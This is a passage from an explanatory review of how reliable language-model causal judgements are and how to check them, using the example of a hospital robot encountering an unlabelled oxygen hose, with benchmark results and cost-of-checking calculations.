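The model's claims helped both methods at every size, although the gains were small on the larger graphs. With 15 variables, plain hard constraints did slightly better than argumentation. One reason is that faulty tests had removed links the model was right about. In one type of 15-variable graph, this blocked 14% of the correct arrows the model had required.

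When the model's claims were poor and the test results were good, adding the claims lowered F1 by 0.122 on average, a loss that doesn't show in the overall averages. F1 fell because the program rejected correct test results to accommodate false claims. This happened mainly when the model received descriptions of the variables as well as their names. With names alone, the worst average loss was 0.013. The descriptions usually improved the claims, but they came from a language model that had been given an account of the correct graph, and a hospital's own equipment lists would not be written with that knowledge.

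### The case for giving models no vote

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* argues against even soft priors, mainly because the mathematical guarantees of discovery algorithms hold only if any outside knowledge is reliable. Lyu and colleagues, who do use a model to orient edges, acknowledge that their algorithm isn't guaranteed to recover the right graph if it retains a wrong claim from the model.

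The paper also objects to the way many methods apply soft priors, which is to score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data and then add points for agreeing with the model. The score for fit grows with the number of observations, while the points for agreement don't, so either can outweigh the other. But adding the two can be valid, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding their logarithms. For the vacuum cleaner, this gives 1.4 − 2.3 = −0.9. The prior should also matter less as data accumulate. The objection does hold for methods that choose the points arbitrarily or treat a model's stated confidence as a real probability.

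Another objection is that some priors can slow the algorithm down. Many algorithms are fast because they score each variable and its direct causes separately. A prior about a single edge fits this scheme, but a claim such as "wheel load affects bedside oxygen somehow" doesn't, because it may involve several variables at once. Relevance judgements have this problem because they are claims about whole paths.

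The paper's experiments test whether soft priors can correct a model's errors. GPT-4 supplied causal claims for 14 public graphs, and a scoring method combined them with data. When prompts included background text from general sources such as Wikipedia, most of GPT-4's wrong claims remained in the final graph. Other prompts included text that the researchers had edited by hand, often to state the causal links outright. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes with these prompts, but the data still removed few of them. The researchers conclude that some published successes are due more to careful prompts than to soft priors.

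This is a fair warning about a common method, but it doesn't show that every soft prior would fail, because the experiment didn't include one whose weight is learned from the data. Putting the data into the prompt and letting the model weigh it against the prior isn't a solution either. When the researchers tried this on the same 14 graphs, GPT-4o's F1 rose on five and fell on nine, and GPT-3.5 produced no usable answer for 11.

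### Guiding the search without deciding the result

The paper does allow models to help with the search. There are far too many possible graphs to score, so some algorithms start with a collection of candidates and repeatedly alter and combine the best ones. A language model can suggest the starting graphs, the alterations, and which arrow to remove when a graph contains a loop. A standard score based only on data then determines which graph is chosen.

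The researchers tried this on ten public graphs, with 1,000 observations of each. Statistical tests gave the best starting point on small graphs, and language models did better than either statistical method alone on most of the larger ones. After the same number of attempts, GPT-4's suggested changes led to better graphs than random changes did, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as the random methods. However, all ten graphs come from the bnlearn collection, which models may have memorised, so memorisation could explain these results as well as the successes that the paper criticises.

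It is also hard to keep the model's role purely advisory. At the start of the search, the program prunes pairs of variables that the model rates as very unlikely to be causally related. If the search never reconsiders a pruned pair, the pruning acts as a hard "no edge" constraint. And when the data can't determine the direction of an edge, the score can't either, so the search may return whichever graph it reached first, which could be the one the model suggested. A soft prior would also let the model influence the result, but it would make that influence visible.

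The hybrid results are a good argument against giving models no influence at all. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, adding a model's graph raised accuracy on graphs that the model was unlikely to have memorised, and the result was similar on the randomly assembled graphs. Lyu and colleagues also report higher accuracy than existing methods on 13 benchmarks. Their algorithm discards any claim from the model that contradicts the independence tests or would create a loop.

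But these are average gains in F1, and a hospital also has to care about the worst cases. A loss of 0.122 despite good data is the kind of harm critics predict when an algorithm can't discard a claim it has accepted. The evidence therefore supports using models' answers as soft priors, weighted by their track record, but it also supports the critics' objection to using them as hard constraints.

### Before any data arrive

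None of this helps the linen robot when it first encounters an unlabelled hose. With no data, the likelihood ratio is 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that driving over the hose would reduce a patient's oxygen, the hospital can use 0.4 instead if it knows that such answers are right 40% of the time. That correction comes from the model's record on other questions and adds no information about this hose.

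Methods that learn how far to trust a model can't yet guarantee protection against an unreliable prior when there are few observations. Shan and Zhou prove a limit on the average harm such a prior can do, but the limit shrinks only as observations accumulate. In their simulations with 50 observations and a prior that was 90% accurate, learned trust scored 0.765 and full trust scored 0.791, a difference that could be due to chance.

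The other two methods would give opposite results. Without data, an independence test can't detect any link between the hose and the patient. The PC algorithm seeded with a model's graph would keep all of the model's arrows anyway, while the argumentation program would accept none of the model's required arrows, because it accepts an arrow only if a test has detected a link. Installing the first would commit a hospital to believing every warning about a new hose, and installing the second would commit it to ignoring them all.

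## Predicting what an unfamiliar change will affect: tests with known outcomes

A hospital needs to know how often a language model's warnings about new equipment are right before relying on them. The most direct test is to have a model predict what a change will affect, then make the change and check the prediction. Researchers can't do this repeatedly with a patient's oxygen, so they have used games, planning puzzles and software, where a program can make the change and record everything that follows.

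### Direct and indirect effects

When the linen robot drives onto a hose, it directly changes its own position and the load on the hose, and nearly everything else on the ward stays the same. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin et al., 2024) describes how AI researchers have tried since the 1960s to express such facts in logic. The hard part is stating everything that an action leaves unchanged, which is called the frame problem. General rules such as "an object can't be in two places at once" help because researchers don't have to spell out their consequences for every action. With such rules, however, actions have *ramifications*, indirect effects that the description of the action doesn't mention.

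Handa and colleagues give an example with toy blocks. A block is clear if no other block is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Putting another block on it directly changes only what is on top of it, but the block is then no longer clear, and so no longer stable. Bedside oxygen is likewise two steps away from wheel load.

A model that always predicts "no change" would have high accuracy, so a useful test scores the variables that change separately from those that don't.

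### Tests of language models in 2024

Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, gave seven models the starting state of a planning puzzle and a list of actions, and asked for the resulting state. GPT-4 was right 69% of the time and Llama 3, the next best, 39%. GPT-4 scored 90% on a puzzle about a ferry that carries cars, but 16% on one with many kinds of objects. Average success fell by 80% as the list grew from one action to seven. Some answers included the result of an action but kept facts it had made false, such as a car still being on the dock after it had boarded the ferry, or a ball still being in a room when it was in a robot's gripper.

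Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, used 31 text games about everyday science to test GPT-4 separately on direct changes and later ones. If the player turns on a tap, the direct change is that the tap is on, and the later change is that the game fills the cup in the sink. At best, GPT-4 predicted 77.1% of the direct changes and 49.7% of the later ones correctly. The table shows GPT-4's scores when it had to list only what changes.

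| What happens in the game | With rules in the prompt | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes something directly | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| The game's workings then change something | 49.7% | 22.3% |
| The game's workings then change nothing | 93.8% | 91.7% |

Of these results, the last column comes closest to testing a causal prior, because GPT-4 had to rely on what it had already learned about taps and cups. It correctly predicted 92% of the cases in which nothing further happened, but only 22% of those in which something did. A language model that could read the game's code wrote the rules in the middle column. Rules written by a human expert gave 22.2% in the second row, no better than no rules.

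These scores understate how well GPT-4 could judge relevance, though. An answer counted as wrong if any value in it was wrong, so predicting that the bath gets warmer but giving the wrong temperature scored the same as predicting no change, even though only the second answer misjudges relevance. Still, the task was manageable for people. Four of the researchers averaged 80% on a sample from the five games where GPT-4 had done worst, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

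Handa and colleagues tested models on ramifications, the indirect effects of actions, by adding their own rules to public planning puzzles, with chains of up to four indirect effects. When the models had to list the resulting properties, GPT-4o got no questions right and o1-preview got 18.4% right. The published standard errors imply that o1-preview answered 7 of 38 questions correctly, so the percentage is very rough. On true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%, a similar calculation gives about 65% for GPT-4o and 80% for o1-preview.

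GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects, even though the prompt contained the rules that produce them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was repeating the puzzles' original effects from its training data, which couldn't have included the new rules. If so, familiarity with the old puzzles made the new versions harder. The gap between the two question types also suggests that a hospital should ask about each protected variable by name, since a model may recognise an indirect effect that it wouldn't have listed.

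### Signs from newer models

The models in those tests are several generations old, and there is less evidence on indirect effects for current models. *ProRAC* (2025), which describes a method for tracking a situation one action at a time, reports that language models sometimes update only some of the objects an action affects.

*GlobeBench* (2026) compares the state before and after each action to measure how widely its changes spread. Success did not fall consistently as changes spread further. It was 43% for actions that changed nothing and 49%, 37% and 52% for the three wider levels. A decline would suggest that distant effects are harder to predict, but only 86 of the 638 actions in this comparison changed anything, so it could easily have missed a real one.

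Current models also make mistakes about direct effects. *MongoBench* (2026) tests whether they can predict what a database search will match. All four models tested made mistakes on searches that combined easily misunderstood matching rules. Their failures depended more on which rule was involved than on the number of rules or documents, and giving them a sheet of the rules helped unevenly. A model that is reliable about most equipment could therefore be wrong every time about one type of valve, and you couldn't tell from its average score.

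### Predicting what a code change will break

Software is a good place to study indirect effects because a change can pass all its own tests and still break a program elsewhere. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained language models to predict such failures. Each component of a system, such as a service or a library, is either working or broken. The *blast set* of a change *a* made in state *s* contains every component whose condition differs afterwards:

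B(s, a) = {v : v's condition after a ≠ v's condition before a}.

Asking whether a component is in the blast set is a relevance judgement with that component as the protected variable.

The baseline, *reachability*, searches a dependency graph automatically extracted from the code and flags every component with a path to whatever changed. Suppose billing, shipping and newsletter programs all fetch customer records from the same service, and a programmer renames the "email" field. Billing and the newsletter break because they use that field, while shipping reads only the postal address and keeps working. If the graph lacks the newsletter's link to the service, reachability flags only billing and shipping, so half its warnings are false alarms and it misses half the failures.

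Su and colleagues call such missing links *hidden channels*. In their simulated systems, 34.8% of the components that broke could be reached only through a hidden channel.

To supply what the graph lacks, the researchers trained a language model on the outcomes of interventions, meaning changes they had carried out. A program restored the system to a saved state, made one change, ran the tests and recorded what broke. It could then restore the same state and try another change, so any difference in the results came from the changes.

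On 90 changes to simulated systems that it had not seen, the trained model, which was very small at 0.5 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for reachability. Its three training runs scored between 0.537 and 0.611, so the improvement is fairly consistent. The choice of training changes also affected F1. With 100 randomly chosen changes, it was only 0.399, below reachability, but it was 0.529 with 100 changes picked partly because the models were uncertain about them or disagreed with the graph.

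Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the highest F1 in the comparison after training on features such as the type of change and a component's distance from the change, so this improvement didn't require a language model. Four of the paper's six authors also list an affiliation with a company, CausalDynamics.com, which may have a commercial interest in the method.

### What the model knew before training

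Neither 0.431 nor 0.571 measures a causal prior, because reachability uses no language model and the trained model had already seen the outcomes of many similar changes. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring one because it includes Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter coding model with no training on executed changes. The model first listed the components that a planned change might affect, then chose which to update in advance so that they would survive.

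| | Simulated systems, base model | Simulated systems, trained | Real libraries, base model | Real libraries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of affected components it listed | 44% | 59% | 28% | 50% |
| Components left broken per task | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Components updated in advance per task | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

The last row is calculated from the published scores, which deduct 0.25 for each broken component and 0.05 for each update. It assumes the researchers scored the real libraries in the same way as the simulated systems. On the simulated systems, the trained model made about as many updates as the base model but left fewer components broken, so it must have chosen its updates better. On the real libraries, the base model apparently made more updates than the trained one and still left more components broken. Its prior was therefore poor, with many false alarms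 as well as many misses.

The 28% recall is the closest thing here to a measurement of what a pretrained model can foresee about a real system. A frontier model would probably score higher, since the base model has only 3 billion parameters. The base model may also have made some of its errors because the task was unfamiliar, not because it lacked causal knowledge. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare their method with ordinary further training to isolate the benefit of learning from executed consequences.

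The figure could also be too low for the hospital robot, because far more people know what squeezing a hose does than know how one software library uses a function from another. But wards have connections that nobody has described, such as the vacuum cleaner on the same circuit as the oxygen machine, and for those the software result is a better guide.

### Links missing from the graph

The hardest failures to predict were those that could not be expected from the dependency graph, which occurred in 137 of the 984 changes to real libraries that the researchers tested. On these 137 changes, reachability had an F1 of 0.137 and a trained model had an F1 of 0.142. A trained model that was also shown how each component used the changing code had an F1 of 0.198. Since both models had been trained, the improvement came from the extra information. Even the higher score is too low to rely on when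 deciding whether a change is safe.

Scores on hidden channels were better in the simulated systems, at 0.304 for a trained model and 0.189 for reachability. One reason may be that the simulation always leaves a clue when it hides a link, such as a setting that contains the other program's address, while real systems might not. On links in the graph, reachability did better than the trained models. A hospital with a reliable plan of its gas and power lines should therefore use the plan to trace those lines and a language model to suggest connections the plan may lack.

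Su and colleagues also prove that no amount of training can remove all the error when the input leaves the outcome open. Let G be the extracted graph. If a method predicts from G and the change alone, its expected squared error, added up over the components, is at least

E[Var(B(s, a) | G, a)],

the average variation in the blast set among systems that look the same to the method. The corridor gives a simple illustration. In the invented figures used earlier, one unlabelled hose in ten carries oxygen. The best possible estimate for such a hose is 0.1, and its expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A better language model can't improve on this, but a porter who follows the hose to the wall can.

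F1 doesn't fully determine how useful the predictions are, either. A system with several ways to make a change needs to pick the least damaging one, and reachability can't distinguish between options that reach the same components. Choosing by reachability broke an average of 1.43 more components than the best available option, while choosing by the trained model broke 0.59 more. Similarly, a robot with two routes to the linen room could benefit from a rough ranking even if its list of dangers for each route is incomplete.

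The training method would be much harder to transfer to a hospital than these findings would be. Su and colleagues could break and restore a system hundreds of times. A hospital could do this with spare hoses on a test bench, or in a simulator, but not with patients.

### Choosing the variables

A causal graph is only useful for predicting an action's effects if it contains the right variables. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) shows this with simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables whose structural causal models Madapathi built himself. A planner considered six actions, used a learned model to predict three steps ahead, and rejected any action it predicted would push a protected variable past a limit. If it rejected all six, it did nothing.

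The table shows how often the planner made unsafe choices. A score of 0 means it did as well as a planner that knows the true equations, and 1 means it did as badly as one that assumes actions have no effect.

| Model that the planner used | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph over the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best model without a causal graph | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Causal graph over learned latent factors | 0.68 | 0.90 |
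| True causal graph, equations still learned | 0.24 | 0.34 |

*Latent factors* are quantities that a neural network learns to summarise its inputs. The program treated setting a variable, such as the third, as setting the factor with the same number, but nothing in training made the two correspond. The network could still predict ordinary changes by compensating for the mismatch in its other parts, but it failed when the planner considered new actions.

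The advantage over the best model without a graph was within the noise for 10 variables, and the 20-variable results come from only two graphs. The advantage was clearer when the planner had to set two variables at once, which never happened in training. In that test, the scores on the smaller systems were 0.18 and 0.28. This result is the most relevant to novel states, because separate causal mechanisms can combine in ways that are absent from the training data.

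A hospital should therefore ask a language model about variables its robot can change and its staff can recognise, such as wheel load and bedside oxygen. Even with the true graph, about a quarter to a third of the gap remained between the planner's performance when it ignored an action's effects and its performance when it knew the true equations. The planner still had to learn from noisy data how strong each effect was, so a robot can't judge from correct arrows alone whether a light touch on the hose is safe.

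Madapathi tested no language model, and his simulated systems favoured the causal method because they matched its assumptions. He also withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the method reduced safety violations 36-fold. The model in that version had learned a graph with no arrows, and the test required no knowledge of indirect effects.

### When other people act too

In software, usually nothing else happens between the change and the test, but on a ward a nurse may move the hose before the robot reaches it, or a visitor may push a chair against it. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions in two settings where other people's actions can also affect the outcome. One was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. The other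 was Polymarket, where people bet on future events.

The table shows how often each method predicted the next Diplomacy board exactly.

| Method | Knows every player's orders | Knows one player's orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, no further training | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past games | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assume that all known orders succeed | 51.1% | 7.7% |

When the prompt included every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol did worse overall than the simple assumption that all orders succeed. But on rounds where units move and fight, it scored 10.1%, compared with 4.8% for the assumption. Orders often block one another in those rounds, so the model evidently accounted for some of the interactions. When the prompt included only one player's orders, no model beat the assumption on those rounds, and all scored below 2%.

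Predicting the whole board correctly is hard, and the scores for individual pieces are much higher. But GPT-6-Sol could foresee little without the other players' orders. Its F1 for individual pieces was 83.3%, compared with 81.5% for predicting that nothing would move.

Pretraining helped the models learn. Given all the orders, a smaller Qwen3 model trained on 20,000 examples predicted 59.7% of boards correctly when it started from its pretrained weights, but only 32.0% when it started from random ones. Some of this benefit may come from being better at reading the text that describes the board, since pretraining teaches language as well as facts about causes.

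The untrained models were also biased toward predicting no change. On Polymarket, they overestimated the chance that a price would stay the same, and the error grew the further ahead they had to predict. In a relevance judgement, this bias would cause misses, especially for harms that take hours to develop.

A hospital should be more predictable than a game of Diplomacy, because nurses follow routines and will answer questions, while Diplomacy players have reasons to hide their plans. But a model that correctly predicts what the robot's wheels will do to a hose may lack the information that a nurse is about to switch the patient to a different oxygen supply. The robot could get it by asking her.

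## Checking a judgement before relying on it

When a language model judges that the hose in the corridor is harmless, the robot can drive on, or the hospital can have the robot test the judgement first. Some tests need only the model, others need records from the ward, and the most informative need access to the hose or to someone who knows what it carries. Each kind generally takes more time and effort than the one before, so it makes sense to start with the model and stop when the likely benefit of the next test no longer justifies the effort.

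### Asking again

The easiest test is to repeat the question. Repeating it in the same words shows how much the answer varies by chance. Rewording it shows how much the answer depends on the prompt, and asking other models shows how much it depends on one developer's training. Stable answers are probably more reliable, although Kumar and colleagues could not establish that agreement is better than other measures of confidence. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, which keeps only the claims a model makes in all five runs, warns that consensus doesn't guarantee correctness.

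Agreement between models can't reveal an error they all share, and shared errors are likely because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three models misses 10% of real dangers. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same danger one time in 1,000. But if half of each model's misses come from the same gap in their shared training text, all three will miss about 5% of dangers together, fifty times as many. Adding a fourth model with the same gap would hardly lower that rate.

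For a protected variable, disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models classify the hose as safe and one classifies it as unsafe, a majority vote discards the only warning. It is better to prompt each model for its assumption about what the hose carries, because a difference there probably explains the different classifications.

### Looking for contradictions

When researchers ask a model about each pair of variables separately, the answers can contradict each other, which can expose mistakes. For example, the answers may form a loop in which flow affects bedside oxygen and bedside oxygen affects flow. At least one of these answers is wrong unless the system contains feedback, as real wards do when a nurse opens a valve because a patient's oxygen has dropped. A loop is therefore a reason to ask about timing before removing an arrow from the causal graph.

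A model's answers about the links in a causal path can also conflict with its answer about the whole path. It may answer yes when asked whether wheel load reduces flow and whether reduced flow lowers bedside oxygen, but no when asked whether the robot can affect the patient. It may have failed to combine the links, or the last answer may rest on an assumption that the hose has a steel sheath. In either case, the hospital can use the contradiction to decide what to ask next.

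Another test is to shorten the list of variables and check that the new graph is compatible with the original. The edges may differ, since a direct edge from wheel load to bedside oxygen is wrong if flow is on the list but right if flow is removed. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, use a general rule. After dropping some variables, we draw an arrow from X to Y if a causal path runs from X to Y entirely through dropped variables, and a double-headed arrow if X and Y share a dropped common cause. Graphs over different lists are *compatible* if one larger graph could produce them all by this rule. Faller and colleagues developed the test for algorithms that learn from data, so applying it to a language model's answers extends their work.

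They also show that coherence is weak evidence that a judgement is correct. Suppose an algorithm sorts variables by some simple criterion, such as how random their values are, then claims that each variable affects all the later ones and that every pair may also share a hidden common cause. Its graphs are compatible for every possible list of variables, although it uses no information about causes. A language model that ranked variables alphabetically would pass the compatibility test too. So would one that never claimed any arrows, which would be dangerous to rely on in a hospital.

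Coherence tests can therefore detect slips, such as losing track of a link halfway along a path, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. If it treats the hose as part of a vacuum cleaner throughout, its answers may all agree with each other even though the patient is in danger.

### Testing a graph against records

Records can show that a causal graph is wrong, because its missing arrows imply that some variables won't help us predict others. Once we know a variable's direct causes, knowing any other variable that it doesn't affect shouldn't help us predict it. In the oxygen line's graph, wheel load shouldn't help us predict bedside oxygen once we know the flow. In the vacuum cleaner's graph, suction and bedside oxygen should be independent even if we know no other variables. If the ward's records show oxygen falling whenever the cleaner jams, as they might during the repairs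 that put both machines on one circuit, the graph must be missing a link or a common cause.

Some wrong predictions are normal, however. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) checked three graphs that experts accept or have good reason to believe. The data contradicted 8% of the predictions from a graph of proteins in human immune cells, 22% for a group of cloud services, and 50% for a graph of cars and their fuel consumption. Hidden common causes and unreliable independence tests can both produce such failures, so a count of failures means little without a baseline.

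Eulig and colleagues get their comparison by shuffling the graph:

1. They list the independences that the graph predicts, test each one on the data and count the failures.
2. They keep the pattern of arrows but assign the variable names to it at random, then count the failures again.
3. They repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. They work out the share of shuffled graphs that fail no more often than the original. If it exceeds a chosen limit, usually 5%, the original isn't clearly better than a random one, and they call it falsified.

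All three accepted graphs passed this test at the 5% limit. The protein graph came closest to failing, with a share of 3.1%.

Some graphs make too few predictions for this test to work. The graph wheel load → flow → bedside oxygen makes only one, and its three names can be arranged in six ways. Two of these arrangements put flow in the middle and so make the same prediction, including the clearly wrong one in which bedside oxygen affects wheel load. A third of random arrangements therefore do as well as the correct one, far above the 5% limit. Eulig and colleagues calculate this share before looking at any data, and treat a graph as testable only if the share is below the limit. A hospital would have to test a larger graph of the ward's equipment that includes the hose.

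Independence tests also catch missing arrows much better than extra ones. A missing arrow adds a prediction of independence that the data may contradict. An extra arrow only removes such predictions, and a graph that links every pair of variables makes none. Since language models tend to claim too many arrows, their graphs may be hard to contradict only because they predict few independences. The shuffling test would show that such a graph is untestable, but not which arrows to remove.

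A graph can pass the test and still contain serious mistakes. Eulig and colleagues added, removed and reversed arrows in the accepted graphs to imitate experts with partial knowledge. On average, the test rejected the altered versions of all three graphs once there were half as many changes as true arrows. In simulated systems, with a stricter limit of 1%, rejection took 1.5 changes per true arrow. One missing arrow can hide a danger, so a hospital should also check the particular independences between its new equipment and the patient's oxygen.

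The records must also not have been used to produce the graph. A graph taken directly from a language model meets this condition if the ward's data were in neither the model's training data nor its prompt. If the hospital has already used the same records to correct the graph, only the independences it did not use in the correction count as fresh evidence.

A hospital that combines a model's guesses with data can check the combined method by running it on different sets of variables. Suppose the results for flow, oxygen and valve position indicate that flow affects oxygen, but the results for flow, oxygen and breathing rate indicate the reverse. Unless flow and oxygen affect each other, the two results can't both be right. More records might not remove the contradiction, because the method may rest on a false assumption about the ward. The contradiction discredits the method even if the causal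 graph it produces from all the variables happens to be right.

Faller and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated datasets that met their chosen algorithm's assumptions. The graphs the algorithm produced for different sets of variables still often conflicted. The more they conflicted, the more edge errors the algorithm's full graph tended to have, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When Faller and colleagues used the amount of conflict to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the better setting for 68 datasets and the worse one for 28. They don't give a cut-off for an acceptable amount of conflict.

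The hospital has no records to test a graph of a newly appeared hose against. It should run these checks in the months before, to find out how accurate the model is about equipment the ward already uses.

### Asking someone, or trying it

In many learning methods, the learner discovers what an action does by trying it, which is safe only if it can recover from every mistake. In Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to no reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without choosing, and then it is too late. Driving over the hose to see what happens is the same kind of choice.

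A trial is therefore acceptable only if the hospital could repair any damage it caused under every causal graph that is still plausible. Pressing lightly on the hose doesn't qualify, because there may be a patient at the other end and an unfamiliar coupling might close at a touch. Connecting an identical hose to a spare outlet and driving over that one does qualify, and would show whether there is an effect and how large it is. A trial can still miss slow effects, effects on unmeasured variables, and effects that appear only at full load, since a hose that survives an empty trolley may still collapse under an 80 kg robot.

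Asking someone is usually quicker. A nurse can explain what this particular hose is for, which no training text contains, but she can't report a change she doesn't know about, such as one that engineers made overnight.

Plaut argues that machines should ask for help when they are uncertain, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. One person could then supervise many machines, although he concedes that this fails if each person has too many to supervise. He and his collaborators have proved that an agent that learns this way can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes can't be undone. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that its knowledge carries over between similar ones. But an oxygen hose and a vacuum cleaner hose may look almost the same to a robot's camera,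 and applying what the robot has learned about one to the other could be disastrous.

A system also has to recognise when to stop. Plaut's group tested 12 language models as agents on 144 simulated tasks, with another language model grading safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents that they could quit raised average safety by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of being able to quit from that of being reminded about safety. That hardly matters for a hospital deciding whether to add such an instruction to its prompt, because doing so takes almost no effort.

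### When a check is worth its cost

A hospital can't send a porter to every unfamiliar object, so it needs a rule for choosing between driving on, taking precautions and checking. Su and colleagues derive one for changes to software. Let β be the estimated probability of harm, c_act the cost of precautions, c_dmg the cost of the damage and c_chk the cost of a check. The expected costs are:

- β·c_dmg for going ahead;
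- c_act for taking precautions at once;
- c_chk + β·c_act for checking and then taking precautions only if the check reveals a danger.

Without a check, precautions are worthwhile if β exceeds c_act/c_dmg. A check is worthwhile if c_chk + β·c_act (checking, then taking precautions only when the check calls for them) is smaller than both c_act (always taking precautions) and β·c_dmg (never taking them).

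Suppose that precautions, such as taking a longer route, cost 1, the damage costs 50 and asking a nurse costs 0.2.

| Estimated risk (β) | Drive on | Take precautions at once | Check first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.203 | Drive on |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | Check first |
| 0.9 | 45 | 1 | 1.1 | Take precautions at once |

With these values, checking has the lowest expected loss whenever β is between about 0.004 and 0.8. But interrupting a patient's oxygen is surely more than fifty times as bad as delivering linen late. If the damage were rated at 5,000, a check would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.00004, and the robot would ask about nearly everything it couldn't identify.

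A plain yes or no from a model is no use here because it amounts to a β of 1 or 0, and checking is never worthwhile at those values. Su and colleagues get graded risks by sampling many predictions from their model and counting how often each component appears among the casualties. That share measures how consistent the model is, so a model that wrongly leaves out a component every time will give it a risk of 0.

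The rule also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the nurse wrongly clears one in twenty of the dangerous hoses. Checking then has an average loss of about 0.55, which is still less than the loss from taking precautions. If she wrongly clears more than about one in seven, the robot should take the longer route without asking her.

The most serious weakness is that the estimate itself may be wrong. Suppose the model estimates the risk at 0.003 but the true risk is 0.05. The robot drives on, with an expected loss of 2.5 instead of the 0.25 it would have lost by checking. Across 1,000 such hoses, it would harm about 50 patients. The robot gets no warning of the error because the low estimate stops it from checking.

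A check protects against such errors and, if 0.003 is correct, adds only 0.053 to the expected loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 2.3% chance that the true risk is 0.05. To skip the check, a hospital would need good evidence to be about 97.7% sure of the model's estimate. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that chat models' internal probabilities didn't match how often they were right. The mismatch was no smaller in more capable chat models, although answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right.

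Su and colleagues' results show how much overconfidence hurts performance. They compared several strategies on 40 simulated software tasks, using a score that starts at 1 and falls with every precaution, check and broken component.

| Strategy | Score if each check costs 0.01 | Score if each check costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the predictions without checking | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Check where the rule favours it | 0.764 | 0.760 |
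| Check every component | 0.826 | 0.780 |

With accurate risks, the rule should have done about as well as checking everything, or better. Instead, at the lower price, it led to about one check per task, although each task had between four and five components. The most likely reason is that many predicted risks were too close to 0 or 1. Correcting the risks on the training systems raised the score to 0.775 at the lower price but reduced it to 0.738 at the higher one.

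The predictions were more useful for deciding when to run a trial of the whole system, which carried a penalty of 0.05 and revealed everything that would break. Running the trial every time scored 0.823. Running it only when the predicted risks justified the penalty achieved the same score with a fifth as many trials. A rough estimate can therefore help decide when to run a thorough check, even if it can't replace one. However, hospitals seldom have a check as thorough as a trial of a whole software system.

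### What a clean record proves

Another way to judge a model is by its past performance. Suppose it has judged 150 cases harmless and no harm followed. If 2% of such judgements were wrong, the chance of 150 cases without harm would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. One harmful case among the 150 would raise that limit to about 3%.

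Even 2% is not very reassuring, because with the costs above, a check is worthwhile once the risk reaches about 0.4%. It would take about 730 cases without harm to bring the limit down that far. The hospital also has to notice the harms. If a squeezed hose causes trouble an hour later, staff might not connect it with the robot.

Checking a random sample of the objects the model has judged harmless can build a record without waiting for accidents. At 0.2 each, 150 checks cost 30, which is less than one accident. The calculation holds only if the sample is random, although checks aimed at likely weak points are better for finding unknown dangers. Su and colleagues tried both approaches on real software libraries. Among changes that passed their own tests, 24.4% of those aimed at past failures of the dependency graph exposed a missing link, compared with 15.7% of randomly chosen ones. But a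 model trained further on the random changes gave more accurate probabilities, with a mean squared error of 0.143 compared with 0.164.

The deeper problem is that the 2% limit applies only if future cases come from the same pool as past ones, which by definition we can't assume for a novel state. From 150 harmless encounters with mops, trolleys and power cables, the hospital has learned a good deal about those objects but very little about an unlabelled hose.

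A partial remedy is to imitate novelty by setting aside whole kinds of equipment. The hospital could leave out everything to do with pumps while it chooses its prompts, worked examples and cut-offs, and then test the model on pumps. This shows whether those choices work outside the cases used to make them. Pumps still aren't new to the model, because its training data covers them, and renaming them would hide only the label. The test should therefore include objects that can't be in the training data, such as a coupling that the hospital's technician has just made.

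Such a test has to cover many kinds of equipment, because cases of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 150 clean cases consist of 30 from each of five kinds. If the model is either right or wrong about a whole kind, the hospital has only five independent results. It can say with 95% confidence only that the model is wrong about fewer than 45% of kinds. The limit would be about 10% with 30 kinds, and 2% again with 150.

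Even that limit depends on the assumption that the next kind of object comes from the same pool as those in the test. Plaut points out that the world keeps changing, so a system may eventually encounter a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it. A hospital can rely less on this assumption by keeping separate records for each kind of equipment and requiring a check for any kind without one.

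### The sequence applied to the hose

The robot stops before it reaches the hose. Stopping is normally easy to undo, but a parked robot can block a corridor that staff need in an emergency, so the robot pulls over to the side.

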